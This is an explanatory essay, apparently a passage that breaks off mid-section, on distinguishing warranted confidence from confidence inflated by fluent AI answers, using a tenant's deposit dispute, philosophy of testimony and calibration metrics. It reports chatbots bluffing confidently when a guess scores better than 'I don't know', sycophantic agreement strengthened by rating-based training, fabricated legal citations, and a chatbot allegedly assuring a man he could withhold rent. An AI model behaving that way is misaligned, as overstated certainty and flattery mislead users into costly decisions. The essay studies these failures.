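# How to Distinguish Confidence Gained from Sound Reasoning from Confidence Produced by Persuasive AI Answers

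## Confidence, doubt and what an AI answer adds

People ask AI chatbots about law, health, money and much else, and they usually come away more confident. Some of that added confidence rests on good evidence or sound reasons given in the exchange, and some comes from answers that would have sounded just as good had they been false. Philosophers have long asked what separates deserved from undeserved confidence, and psychologists now measure how confidence changes when people use AI.

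Suppose a landlord has kept part of a tenant's deposit to pay for repainting. She suspects that the deduction is unlawful and would put her confidence at 60%. After describing the case to a chatbot and reading its replies for ten minutes, she is 90% sure. Being right would not be enough to justify the extra 30 points, since a lucky guess can also be right. Her situation is common. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier survey of lay people in which willingness to ask a chatbot for legal advice ranged from 25% for civil disputes to 58% for tenancy law.

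### Being confident and being right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes two forms of belief. A person can either believe something or not, and can also be more or less sure of it. Confidence is how likely a person thinks a claim or their own answer is to be true, from 0 to 100%.

Accuracy is the share of a person's answers that are correct. Ten minutes of reading the chat can change the tenant's confidence, but not whether the deduction is unlawful, which depends on the law and the state of the walls. Measuring accuracy also takes more than one answer. Whether her claim turns out true or false, that result can't show that 90% was the wrong number, because things that are 90% likely still fail to happen one time in ten.

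Two tenancy disputes that reached the press in November 2026 show how little we can tell from an outcome about whether someone's confidence was justified. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a south London renter called David who challenged a rent increase of £17.92 a month. He looked up similar properties on a listings site, then had an AI model draft the paperwork and check his work. The tribunal agreed with him and ordered the landlord to cut the rent by about $279 a month. In Denmark, Klaus Elmfelt is suing OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He alleges that the chatbot repeatedly assured him he could withhold rent without losing his home, according to *Danish man is suing OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for his eviction* (Thorsen, 2026). The authorities evicted him in June 2026. *60-Year-Old Man Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Cost Him His Home*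 (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that his complaint cites replies such as "Legally impossible" and "100% settled Danish tenancy law". No court has yet ruled on his claims.

David and Elmfelt were both sure enough to act, but neither the tribunal's ruling nor the eviction proves by itself whether their confidence was deserved, since people with poor reasons sometimes win. A better reason to think David's was deserved is that he already had figures for comparable rents before he asked the AI for anything.

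Immanuel Kant also separated how strongly a person holds something to be true from whether the person's grounds justify holding it that strongly, according to Silva's *On Believing and Being Convinced*. Opinion is the weakest state, conviction is stronger and certainty is the strongest. Silva also distinguishes confidence from conviction, which he takes to be roughly the strength of a person's disposition to rely on a claim. Someone with one ticket in a huge lottery may be more than 99% confident of losing and still not throw the ticket away. Similarly, the tenant might report 90% confidence but not be ready to send the landlord a formal demand.

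What she should want is warranted confidence, meaning confidence no higher than her evidence and reasons support.

### The option of not answering

Before she opened the chat, the tenant could have answered yes, answered no, or said that she didn't know. Suspending judgment means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", because the evidence is not enough. The philosopher Friedman calls it the "maybe" option beside belief and disbelief. It takes more than having no opinion. McGrath points out in *Being Neutral* that a rock has no beliefs but does not suspend judgment. Friedman's *Suspended Judgment* treats suspension as an attitude in its own right, that of being undecided on a question.

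Del Rio argues that suspension cannot be reduced to a level of confidence, such as about 50%, without serious problems, and the tenant's case suggests why. At 60% confidence, she might say "probably unlawful" and write to the landlord, or she might say "I don't know yet" and look for the rule. Her confidence is the same in both cases, but in the second she treats the question as open and keeps working on it.

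Suspending judgment protects people from acting on false beliefs, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In the paper's experiments, people with access to an AI almost never answered "I don't know".

### Why the answers sound sure

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece according to what is likely to come next. Developers build the model in two main stages, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to both.

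In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge collection of text. The model reproduces spelling, grammar and tone very well because they follow patterns that recur everywhere. Isolated facts such as birthdays are harder because they follow no pattern, and a model whose training text contained a birthday once or never can still produce a date in the right form. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

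Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. They show that the share of errors in the text a model generates is, roughly, at least twice the share of statements it would get wrong if it were used to sort them into valid and invalid. As a rule of thumb for facts without a pattern, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The model's chance of getting a local rule about repainting wrong lies between its chances for spelling and for birthdays, depending on how much people have written about the rule.

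In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model toward answers that score well. Some of the scores come from tests, and most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right, for example, averages 0.1 points rather than zero. Kalai and colleagues compare this with students who bluff in exams, and observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn".

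Other scores come from people, who see two or more answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers commonly train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot to give answers that model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible made-up answer can outscore one that admits uncertainty.

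Ratings may also encourage sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or praise the user whatever the facts. Agreement alone is not a sign of sycophancy, because a chatbot that agrees with the tenant is right if the deduction really is unlawful. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement only when, given the facts, the AI should have corrected or qualified what the user said.

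By that stricter measure, raters seem to favour flattery less than is usually claimed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human choices between answers. In the collection with the widest gap, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%; in the one with the narrowest gap, the figures were almost equal. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, raters clearly favoured validating answers in one collection but slightly disfavoured them in another. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also describes the earlier evidence that training on ratings strengthens sycophancy as mostly observational. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect in use. When they placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate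 agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A chatbot that keeps notes on the tenant may therefore be more likely to take her side.

These examples don't show that chatbots are usually wrong. The birthday example comes from a single model, which the researchers tried in May 2025. Marcoccia and colleagues tested three newer models on small visual details in films and found that they were often correct, although all three failed on the hardest question. The tenant's difficulty is that a wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one.

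### Four things an answer can supply

The replies she read may have contained new evidence, such as the wording of the deposit rule or a tribunal's decision in a similar case. She can and should check such evidence against the official text, because an invented citation looks just like a real one. Schneiders and colleagues recount *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case in which a lawyer suing an airline relied on earlier cases that a chatbot had made up.

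An argument she can follow is useful even without new facts. Suppose she already knew that a landlord may charge for damage but not for ordinary wear, and that the paint was eight years old when she left. The chatbot combines these facts into an argument that the faded old paint is ordinary wear, so the landlord cannot charge her for it. She now has a better reason than before, and could explain it to the landlord without mentioning the chatbot. She could also find the weak step, which is the assumption that the scratches by the door count as fading.

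She might instead have skipped the reasoning and taken the chatbot's word for the conclusion, as people do with a doctor or a weather forecast. That is reasonable if the source has a good track record. Marcoccia and colleagues grant that following AI advice is usually rational, since it makes sense to defer to good advice. But the track record has to cover questions of the same kind, because a chatbot's success in mathematics is little evidence that it knows the deposit rules in one particular city.

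The rest is only manner, such as fluency, length, warmth and a tone of certainty, and a chatbot could give all of these to an answer for the landlord's side. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how manner affects readers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants, most of whom lacked expertise in the subjects, read a model's answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. They overestimated it when given the model's default explanations. Longer explanations raised their estimates even when the extra length did not improve accuracy, and more certain wording also shifted them. The study used older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o), but the result is mainly about readers.

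Legal advice is a more ambiguous case. Schneiders and colleagues showed people in the UK advice from a lawyer and from a chatbot without naming the source, and participants were more willing to act on the chatbot's. In one example, where a neighbour is about to knock down a house without permission, the lawyer cites section 57 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 and the chatbot cites section 196. Few lay readers could tell which section matters, so some of the preference probably came from how the advice read, though some may have come from better content.

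In contrast, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two datasets and found no evidence that they substantially affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. However, it measured this match by how steeply accuracy rose with confidence, and that slope could stay much the same if a style of explanation made everyone more confident by an equal amount.

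A real answer usually mixes all four ingredients, and each of them can persuade. Persuasion is compatible with reason, because sound arguments also persuade. If the tenant reads the actual rule, sees that it covers her walls and moves from 60% to 90% confidence, the chatbot has persuaded her, and staying at 60% would be odd. We can't tell from the size of a gain in confidence which ingredient produced it.

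Tone can also be informative. If a friend says "definitely" only after checking, the word is evidence that they checked. Steyvers and colleagues got a similar effect from a chatbot by matching the wording of its explanations to the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer. When explanations sounded unsure at low probabilities, readers became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. If the chatbot would have sounded confident whether or not its answer was correct, its tone gives the tenant no evidence that the answer is correct.

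Whether she deserves to be 90% confident that the deduction is unlawful depends on which of three accounts we use. On the first, she deserves it if she understands why the deduction is unlawful. On the second, she deserves it if about nine in ten of the claims she holds at 90% after conversations like this one turn out true. On the third, she deserves it only if her claim would have fared worse in the conversation had the deduction been lawful.

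## The view that confidence is earned by grasping the reasons

In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, Gorgias, a famous teacher of public speaking, tells Socrates that his art produces persuasion. Socrates replies that teachers persuade too, since a pupil who learns arithmetic comes to accept what the teacher says. The two agree that learning something differs from believing it, because only belief can be false. Persuasion can therefore give people either knowledge or mere belief, and Gorgias concedes that speakers in law courts and assemblies produce only belief.

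Gorgias boasts that he has often gone with his brother or other doctors to visit patients, and has talked them into taking medicine or accepting surgery after the doctor had failed to persuade them. The patients may well have believed correctly that the treatment would help, but they hadn't learned why, and Gorgias, who was no doctor, couldn't have taught them. Socrates concludes that a speaker without knowledge can convince an ignorant audience more easily than an expert can.

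On the first account of deserved confidence, the tenant who moved from 60% to 90% deserves that confidence only if they learned why the deduction is unlawful. Socrates doubts that a speaker could teach a large crowd about such important matters in a short time. Ten minutes with a chatbot is also short, but the tenant can interrupt, ask what "ordinary wear" means and raise objections, much as Socrates does with Gorgias. Plato's distinction doesn't rule out learning from a chatbot.

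The main argument for this account is that someone who sees why a claim holds also sees what would undermine it. If the tenant has followed the argument about ordinary wear and her old paint, she knows that her case gets weaker if the painter's invoice also covers the scratches by the door, and much weaker if the paint turns out to be two years old. She can adjust her confidence as new facts come in. If she has only accepted the conclusion, she can't tell which facts matter, and she can only ask the chatbot again when she learns a new one.

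### Kant's test

Kant made a similar distinction between conviction and persuasion in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He calls a judgment conviction if its ground is objectively sufficient, meaning that it holds for anyone who can reason. (Silva uses "conviction" differently, for how far a person is disposed to rely on a claim.) In persuasion, the ground lies only in the particular character of the person judging, who mistakes it for an objective one. The tenant's dislike of her landlord and her wish to get the money back are both grounds of this kind.

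Kant thinks that people can't tell conviction from persuasion by looking inward, because persuasion feels like conviction to the person who has it. His test would have the tenant share her judgment with other people and find out whether her grounds have the same effect on their reason as on hers. If people with different characters and interests all agree, we can at least presume that they agree because of the thing they are judging. A friend who has never met the landlord won't share the tenant's dislike, but the wording of the deposit rule should convince the friend as much as it convinces her. *Some Remarks about the Difference between Überzeugung und Überredung* (2023) connects this need for other people with Kant's defence of free expression.

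According to Kant, the test can detect a judgment that holds only for the person who makes it, but it can't produce conviction. He adds that some causes of illusion are part of human nature, so they can still mislead us after we have recognized them. If the tenant forwards the whole chat to her friend, the chatbot's polished paragraphs may persuade them both, and their agreement will prove little. The test is fairer if she passes on only the rule, the facts and the step that connects them.

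He also mentions betting as a test. A man who sounds certain may be willing to stake one ducat, a gold coin, but not ten, and only then notice that he could be wrong. But a bet measures how firmly someone holds a view, and people can stake a great deal on bad grounds.

Scholars disagree about what Kant meant by persuasion. The usual reading is that a persuaded person feels sure and wrongly believes that their grounds are sufficient. Gava argues in *Kant on Conviction and Persuasion* that this is only one case. He reads persuasion as any judgment that rests on a mistaken assessment of one's own grounds, and says it can affect partial confidence as well as certainty. On this reading, the tenant, who is 90% sure and knows she might be wrong, could still be persuaded in Kant's sense if her reasons support only 70%.

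Gava also discusses the distinction in Kant's lectures on logic between probability and verisimilitude, or seeming truth, which helps with the number itself. To judge how probable something is, we have to compare the grounds we have with the grounds that would be enough for certainty. Often we compare them only with the grounds on the other side, which gives us verisimilitude. If the chatbot lists five points in the tenant's favour and one in the landlord's, she can't turn that count into a probability unless she knows what would settle the matter, such as the rule's exact wording, the age of the paint and the condition of the walls when she moved in. Kant doesn't forbid provisional judgments of this kind, but it is a mistake to treat a longer list as a measure of how likely the claim is.

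### Believing because of the reasons

A person can have good reasons for a belief but hold it because of something else. A standard example is a juror who has heard conclusive evidence of guilt but believes the defendant is guilty only out of prejudice. Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. Most think a person deserves credit for a belief only if it has the right basis.

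Suppose the tenant's flatmate reads the same chat, including the argument about wear and old paint, and also ends up 90% sure. When asked which rule applies and why, the tenant can state it and show how it covers her walls. The flatmate says that the chatbot was very clear about it. Both read the reasons, but only the tenant's confidence is based on them. In the modern version of Plato's and Kant's view, she has therefore earned her added confidence and the flatmate hasn't.

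It's harder to say what it means to base a belief on a reason. On the simplest theory, which is causal, a belief is based on a reason if the reason produced or sustains it. But a reason can cause a belief in the wrong way. The tenant might be so relieved when she reads the rule that she becomes sure, without seeing how the rule applies to her wall. Other philosophers therefore require that the person take the reason to support the belief. That requirement may be too strict, since young children seem to believe things for good reasons without having any view about whether those reasons support their beliefs.

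John Turri argues in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* (2010) that the person must also use the reasons well. Someone could start from the right rule and facts but connect them with a bad principle, such as "tenants always win these cases".

A rough test is to take the reason away and see whether the confidence falls. If an old invoice shows that the landlord repainted two years ago, the tenant should become less sure, while the flatmate may stay at 90%. The test can mislead when two causes are each strong enough alone. If the tenant followed the argument and also liked the chatbot's tone, she might stay confident after the argument fails, even though her confidence had partly rested on it. This mixture is probably common in real conversations, and people's own reports of why they believe something may not separate the two causes.

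### The feeling of having understood

The most serious objection to this view is that the flatmate may sincerely feel she has understood. If people judge whether they have grasped the reasons by how clear an answer seems, whatever makes it seem clear will also make their confidence seem deserved.

In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen explains why we rely on the feeling of clarity. Nobody has time to investigate every question to the end, so we need some sign that we have thought about a matter enough for now. Nguyen suggests that we treat confusion as a signal to keep going and clarity as a signal to stop. He considers this a reasonable rule of thumb for people with limited time, as long as clarity goes together with understanding often enough.

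But the rule has a weakness that others can exploit. Listeners stop looking for flaws once an explanation feels complete, so one that merely seems clear only has to feel complete before they reach its first flaw. Nguyen adds that someone who wants to imitate understanding has an advantage over someone who wants to convey it. The imitator can make an explanation more satisfying by leaving out the awkward exceptions that an honest one has to include.

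Nguyen presents his account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. The best evidence he cites concerns a simpler feeling, the ease of taking something in. People are more likely to believe a statement when it is familiar or when the font is easy to read. Reber and Unkelbach, whom he cites, concluded that ease is a useful guide to truth when people meet more true statements than false ones, and that it becomes more reliable as the share of true statements grows.

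His examples are conspiracy theories and numerical rankings, not chatbots. Still, he stresses that an environment can exploit people's weaknesses without anyone intending it. In *Hostile Epistemology*, he compares this with food companies that try out recipes and keep whatever sells, ending up with products full of sugar and salt. Developers who train chatbots on people's ratings could produce overly clear answers in the same way, because raters often prefer fluent replies to hedged ones.

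### How well people judge their own understanding

In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured the gap between how well people think they understand something and how well they actually do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations for four of these. Next they tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

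The later ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, one likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. A tenant could make a similar mistake if she learned what to write to her landlord and thought she therefore knew why the law was on her side.

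The ratings didn't fall only because people discovered specific gaps in their knowledge, such as being unable to explain a zipper. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested that explanation in three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. In the first, 240 participants rated six devices, explained one and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the device they had explained and also for the other five, even though failing to explain a zipper can't reveal a gap in what someone knows about helicopters.

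The second experiment, with 327 participants, added a comparison group who copied a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, about half as much as in the groups who explained. A third experiment, with 264 participants, covered devices, natural events such as snow, and political topics such as the effect of trade with China. Ratings fell again after people explained something, whether or not it was the topic they were rating, and fell less in the comparison group.

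So part of the drop comes from answering the same question twice, and another part seems to be a general loss of confidence that spreads from one subject to others. These results support the main finding that people tend to overrate their understanding. They also make a person's self-rating, even a lowered one, a less reliable measure of what they know about a particular subject. None of the experiments asked about tenancy law, but Meyers and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found the illusion for policies such as a flat tax, so it isn't limited to machines.

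Being given an explanation may make people more overconfident. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* lists it as one of four likely reasons why people overestimate what they have learned from online videos. Viewers see each step work without having to produce any of the steps themselves, and readers of a chatbot's answer are in much the same position.

### Searching the internet and feeling knowledgeable

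In a related set of nine experiments, published in 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil studied where people think their knowledge is. In the basic design, one group looked up explanations online for common questions, such as how a zipper works, while another group answered the same questions without the internet. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they could answer questions on six unrelated subjects without outside help. The people who had searched online gave themselves higher ratings.

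Several of the experiments tested other explanations. The difference remained when the comparison group read the same text the searchers had found, so the information alone didn't account for it. It also remained when the searches found no answer. In another version, participants picked the brain scan they thought would match their own brain while answering, and searchers picked scans showing more activity. Fisher interprets the results as an illusion in which people mistake online information for their own knowledge.

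The evidence since then is mixed but mostly favourable. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, reproduced the effect in four experiments. Participants who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than those who only read the same explanations. But Bittner and Storm (2021), in *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, found no conclusive evidence that searching changed how people rated their own knowledge. *Google effects on memory*, a review that pooled research up to June 2023, linked frequent internet searching to differences in how people rate their own thinking and memory, but this link can't establish that searching caused the differences.

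A chatbot differs from a search engine in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. The tenant doesn't have to choose between pages or piece an answer together, which could make the finished argument feel more like her own. But the chatbot also answers back, which may remind her that the knowledge is somewhere else. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as outside sources become easier to consult, and names AI among those sources. The search experiments make the prediction plausible, but they didn't test it.

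### What someone who understands can do

Defenders of the view can accept all of these findings. The experiments are evidence that the feeling of understanding is unreliable, but on this view people earn confidence by grasping the reasons, not by feeling that they have grasped them. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding, and adds that scientists may suffer from the illusion too. If people can feel that they understand something when they don't, we should test their understanding by what they can do with it.

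Nguyen's description of real understanding suggests what to test. People who understand a subject see how its parts connect, and can explain it to others, make predictions and sort new cases correctly. Kant applies a similar standard to a pupil who has learned a whole philosophical system by heart, with its definitions and proofs, and calls him "a plaster-cast of a living man". If someone disputes one of the definitions, the pupil doesn't know where to get another, because he knows only what his teacher gave him.

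For the tenant, the most revealing of these tests is a new case. Suppose a friend has the same landlord and the same faded walls, but the paint is only two years old, or there is a burn mark beside the cooker. If the tenant has grasped the reason, she will see that the newer paint weakens her friend's case and that a burn is damage, not wear, whereas if she has learned only that deductions for repainting are unlawful, she will give the same answer in both cases. She could also try to predict the landlord's reply, and would probably expect him to bring up the scratches.

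Being able to explain a view is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Nguyen's conspiracy theorists explain things constantly, and he quotes flat-Earth believers who say the theory makes the world feel more manageable. Their theory lets them explain nearly anything, including why experts disagree with them. A useful test therefore needs questions the believer can get wrong and an independent way to check the answers. In tenancy law, official guidance and published decisions can provide that check. Nguyen notes that morality and taste have no such obvious check, unlike bridge-building, where bad theories lead to collapsed bridges. The reply is therefore weaker for a person who asks a chatbot whether to forgive a friend.

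Nguyen also has a reservation about testing in general. The philosopher J. D. Trout argues that scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge explanations by their predictions. Nguyen thinks that this may suit science, where communities work on a problem for generations, but that people making everyday decisions need a quicker way of knowing when to stop investigating. He is right that the tenant can't investigate everything, but trying one new case takes only a minute or two and seems worthwhile when she is about to start a dispute over her deposit.

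Passing such a test doesn't guarantee that the claim is true. If the chatbot invented the rule, the tenant could understand the argument perfectly, apply it to every new case and be wrong each time. She needs good grounds for believing the premises as well as an understanding of how they lead to the conclusion. For the wording of a rule, she will almost always have to rely on what somebody told her.

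### Believing experts

That dependence leads to the second main objection, which is that if only a grasp of the reasons could earn confidence, hardly anyone would deserve to be confident of anything in modern science. We believe doctors about our blood tests and engineers about bridges, usually without being able to follow their reasons, and it would be foolish not to. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) gives the example of a physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have done or checked all of the work, so even the people who made the discovery had to rely on one another. Mathematicians are in a similar position when they accept a machine-checked proof that no one has read in full.

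In psychology, Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, finds that lay people's explanations are coarse and full of gaps, and that most people overestimate how good their explanations are (the illusion of explanatory depth). But he suggests that scientists may not be so different. In his view, science succeeds because scientists have learned to draw on what others understand. The illusion is then less worrying, if people know whom to rely on.

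Philosophers who study testimony, or learning from what others tell us, have answered the objection in several ways. David Hume held that we trust reports because experience has taught us how often similar reports match the facts. On this approach, a patient who can't follow the doctor's reasons can still grasp good reasons for trusting the doctor. The original view can then be kept in a wider form, in which a person earns confidence by grasping either the reasons for the claim or the reasons for trusting its source.

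Thomas Reid thought Hume's standard for trusting testimony was too demanding. Children believe what they are told long before they can check anyone's record, and they could hardly learn otherwise. Reid proposed that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe others, so we may trust what people say unless we have reason to doubt it. It isn't clear that this default covers chatbots, because Reid based it on human nature, whereas a chatbot's answers come from training in which a confident guess could score better than "I don't know".

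A more recent answer makes trust depend on a relationship between speaker and listener. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that someone who tells us something assures us that it is true and takes responsibility for its truth. A lawyer who advises the tenant does this, and the tenant can complain or sue if the advice is careless. The chatbot can produce the words of an assurance, but it isn't obvious that anyone takes responsibility for a particular reply as the lawyer does. If Moran is right, the tenant should treat the reply more like an instrument reading, and she needs some reason to think the instrument works.

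Each answer still has to explain how a non-expert can recognise an expert. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), lists the kinds of evidence a beginner can use: how the experts argue against each other, whether other experts agree, what qualifications they have, what interests might bias them and how often they have been right. Nguyen's *Hostile Epistemology* reminds us that several of these are easy to fake. People look for medical degrees and university names because they can't assess the expertise directly, and a fraud can display the same signs. People may also take section numbers and legal phrasing in a chatbot's answer as signs of expertise.

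Some defenders of the original view reply that testimony can make confidence reasonable but doesn't provide understanding. A tenant who simply believes a good housing lawyer may reasonably be 90% sure, although she couldn't argue the case herself or say what would follow if the paint were newer. This reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up the claim that people can earn confidence only by grasping the reasons.

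The wider version, in which reasons for trust also count, keeps more of the original idea and fits ordinary life better. It also means that when the tenant takes the chatbot's answer on trust, she needs to know how often answers like it have turned out to be right. Studying its argument more closely won't tell her whether 90% is too high.

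## The view that confidence is earned by being right as often as one expects

Suppose the tenant's city has a housing advice line that answers 95% of deposit questions correctly. She calls, describes her walls and hears that the deduction is unlawful, but she can't follow the adviser's explanation. On this view, she can still justifiably be 95% sure, because people who believe the advice line about deposits are right 95% of the time.

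Alvin Goldman gave this idea its best-known philosophical form in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He argued that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, such as good eyesight, and that the believer doesn't need to know why the process works. People were right to trust their eyes long before anyone understood the retina. By extension, a way of forming beliefs that is right 70% of the time supports 70% confidence in the beliefs it produces.

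A practical argument also supports this view. Suppose a tribunal case would cost the tenant £300 and win her £400 if she is right. At 90% confidence, her expected return is £360, so she should go ahead. At 65%, it is £260, so she should drop the case. If she is regularly 90% sure of claims that are true only 65% of the time, she will keep paying for cases that lose money on average, however well she understood the arguments for them.

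On this view, the tenant and her flatmate are in the same position. The flatmate's only reason is that the chatbot was very clear, but she has earned 90% confidence if nine in ten of the claims she accepts this way are true.

### Three ways to score confidence

To compare confidence with results, researchers collect many answers from the same person or model, with a confidence for each. The simplest measure is the average excess:

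overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

Opposite errors can cancel out in this average. Someone who is 20 points too sure about half the questions and 20 points too unsure about the rest would score zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by grouping answers with similar confidence and measuring the gap within each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, and conf_b and acc_b are the mean confidence and the accuracy in that group. Perfect calibration gives zero. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, point out that the result depends on how one draws the groups, and prefer the Brier score, which needs none:

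Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

In this formula, p_i is the confidence in answer i, written as a number from 0 to 1, and y_i is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A correct answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.81. Someone who is right 65% of the time and can't tell which answers are wrong gets the best average score, 0.2275, by honestly stating 65% for every answer.

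Discrimination needs its own measure, because a person can be well calibrated on average without having any idea which answers are wrong. The usual one is the area under the curve (AUC), named after a graph that people use to calculate it. Take every possible pair of one correct and one wrong answer:

AUC = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

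An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer had a higher confidence than every wrong one.

### A hundred questions, with and without a chatbot

Suppose the tenant answers 100 yes-or-no questions about renting. Working alone, she says she is 60% sure of each answer and gets 55 right. When she answers the same questions with a chatbot's help, she says she is 85% sure of each and gets 65 right. The chatbot has raised her accuracy by 10 points but her confidence by 25, so her overconfidence has grown from 5 points to 20.

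Her Brier score gets slightly worse, rising from 0.250 to 0.268. When someone states the same confidence every time, the score is the square of the excess of confidence over accuracy, plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy) for not knowing which answers are wrong. The second part falls from 0.2475 to 0.2275 because she gets more answers right, but the squared excess rises by more, from 0.0025 to 0.04.

Suppose instead that she says 95% for half of the questions and 75% for the other half, and gets 40 and 25 of them right, respectively. Her mean confidence and accuracy are unchanged, but her AUC is 0.66.

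| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, always 60% | 60% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| With the chatbot, always 85% | 85% | 65% | 0.20 | 0.268 | 0.50 |
| With the chatbot, 95% or 75% | 85% | 65% | 0.20 | 0.248 | 0.66 |
| The same answers, restated as 80% or 50% | 65% | 65% | 0.00 | 0.205 | 0.66 |

In the last row she has learned her results and lowered her numbers to match them. Her calibration error disappears, but her AUC doesn't change. Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct once a person gets feedback, from a source other than the AI, on whether their answers were right. Poor discrimination is harder to fix. If she had said 85% every time, she could lower that to 65%, but she still wouldn't know which 35 answers to doubt.

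### What readers can tell from an answer

These numbers are invented, but Steyvers and colleagues measured the same quantities in real readers. They first recorded the models' internal confidence on 350 multiple-choice exam questions for both GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and on 336 trivia questions for a small version of GPT-4o. Then 122 people each judged 40 of the answers from the default explanations, without seeing that confidence.

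The researchers define the calibration gap as the difference between the model's and the readers' calibration errors, and the discrimination gap as the difference between their AUCs.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, readers of default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
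| AUC, model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, readers of default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, readers of matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Readers of the default explanations were only a little better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities were a much better guide to which answers to doubt, but this information didn't reach the readers. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers to the multiple-choice questions.

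In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest.

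The "matched wording" rows come from a simulation in which Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases from the second experiment where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that worked best on the same data, which probably makes the result look better than it should. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all the cut-offs they tried gave an ECE of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, a smaller improvement over the default explanations.

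Judging confidence better did not lead people to more correct answers. Readers who learn that an answer is doubtful still have to find a better one elsewhere. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

The size of the calibration gap depends partly on which questions the researchers picked. They chose questions spread evenly over the range of the model's internal confidence, so many were hard. GPT-4o correctly answered 63% of the chosen trivia questions, compared with 85% of the 5,000 from which they were drawn. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would look overconfident on such a set. But the selection is a weaker explanation for why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong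 ones, since the mix of easy and hard questions gave them plenty of differences to notice.

### How well models judge their own answers

The tenant can't see a chatbot's internal probabilities, but she can ask it how likely its answer is to be right. If the number it gave matched its accuracy, she could use that number as her own confidence in the answer.

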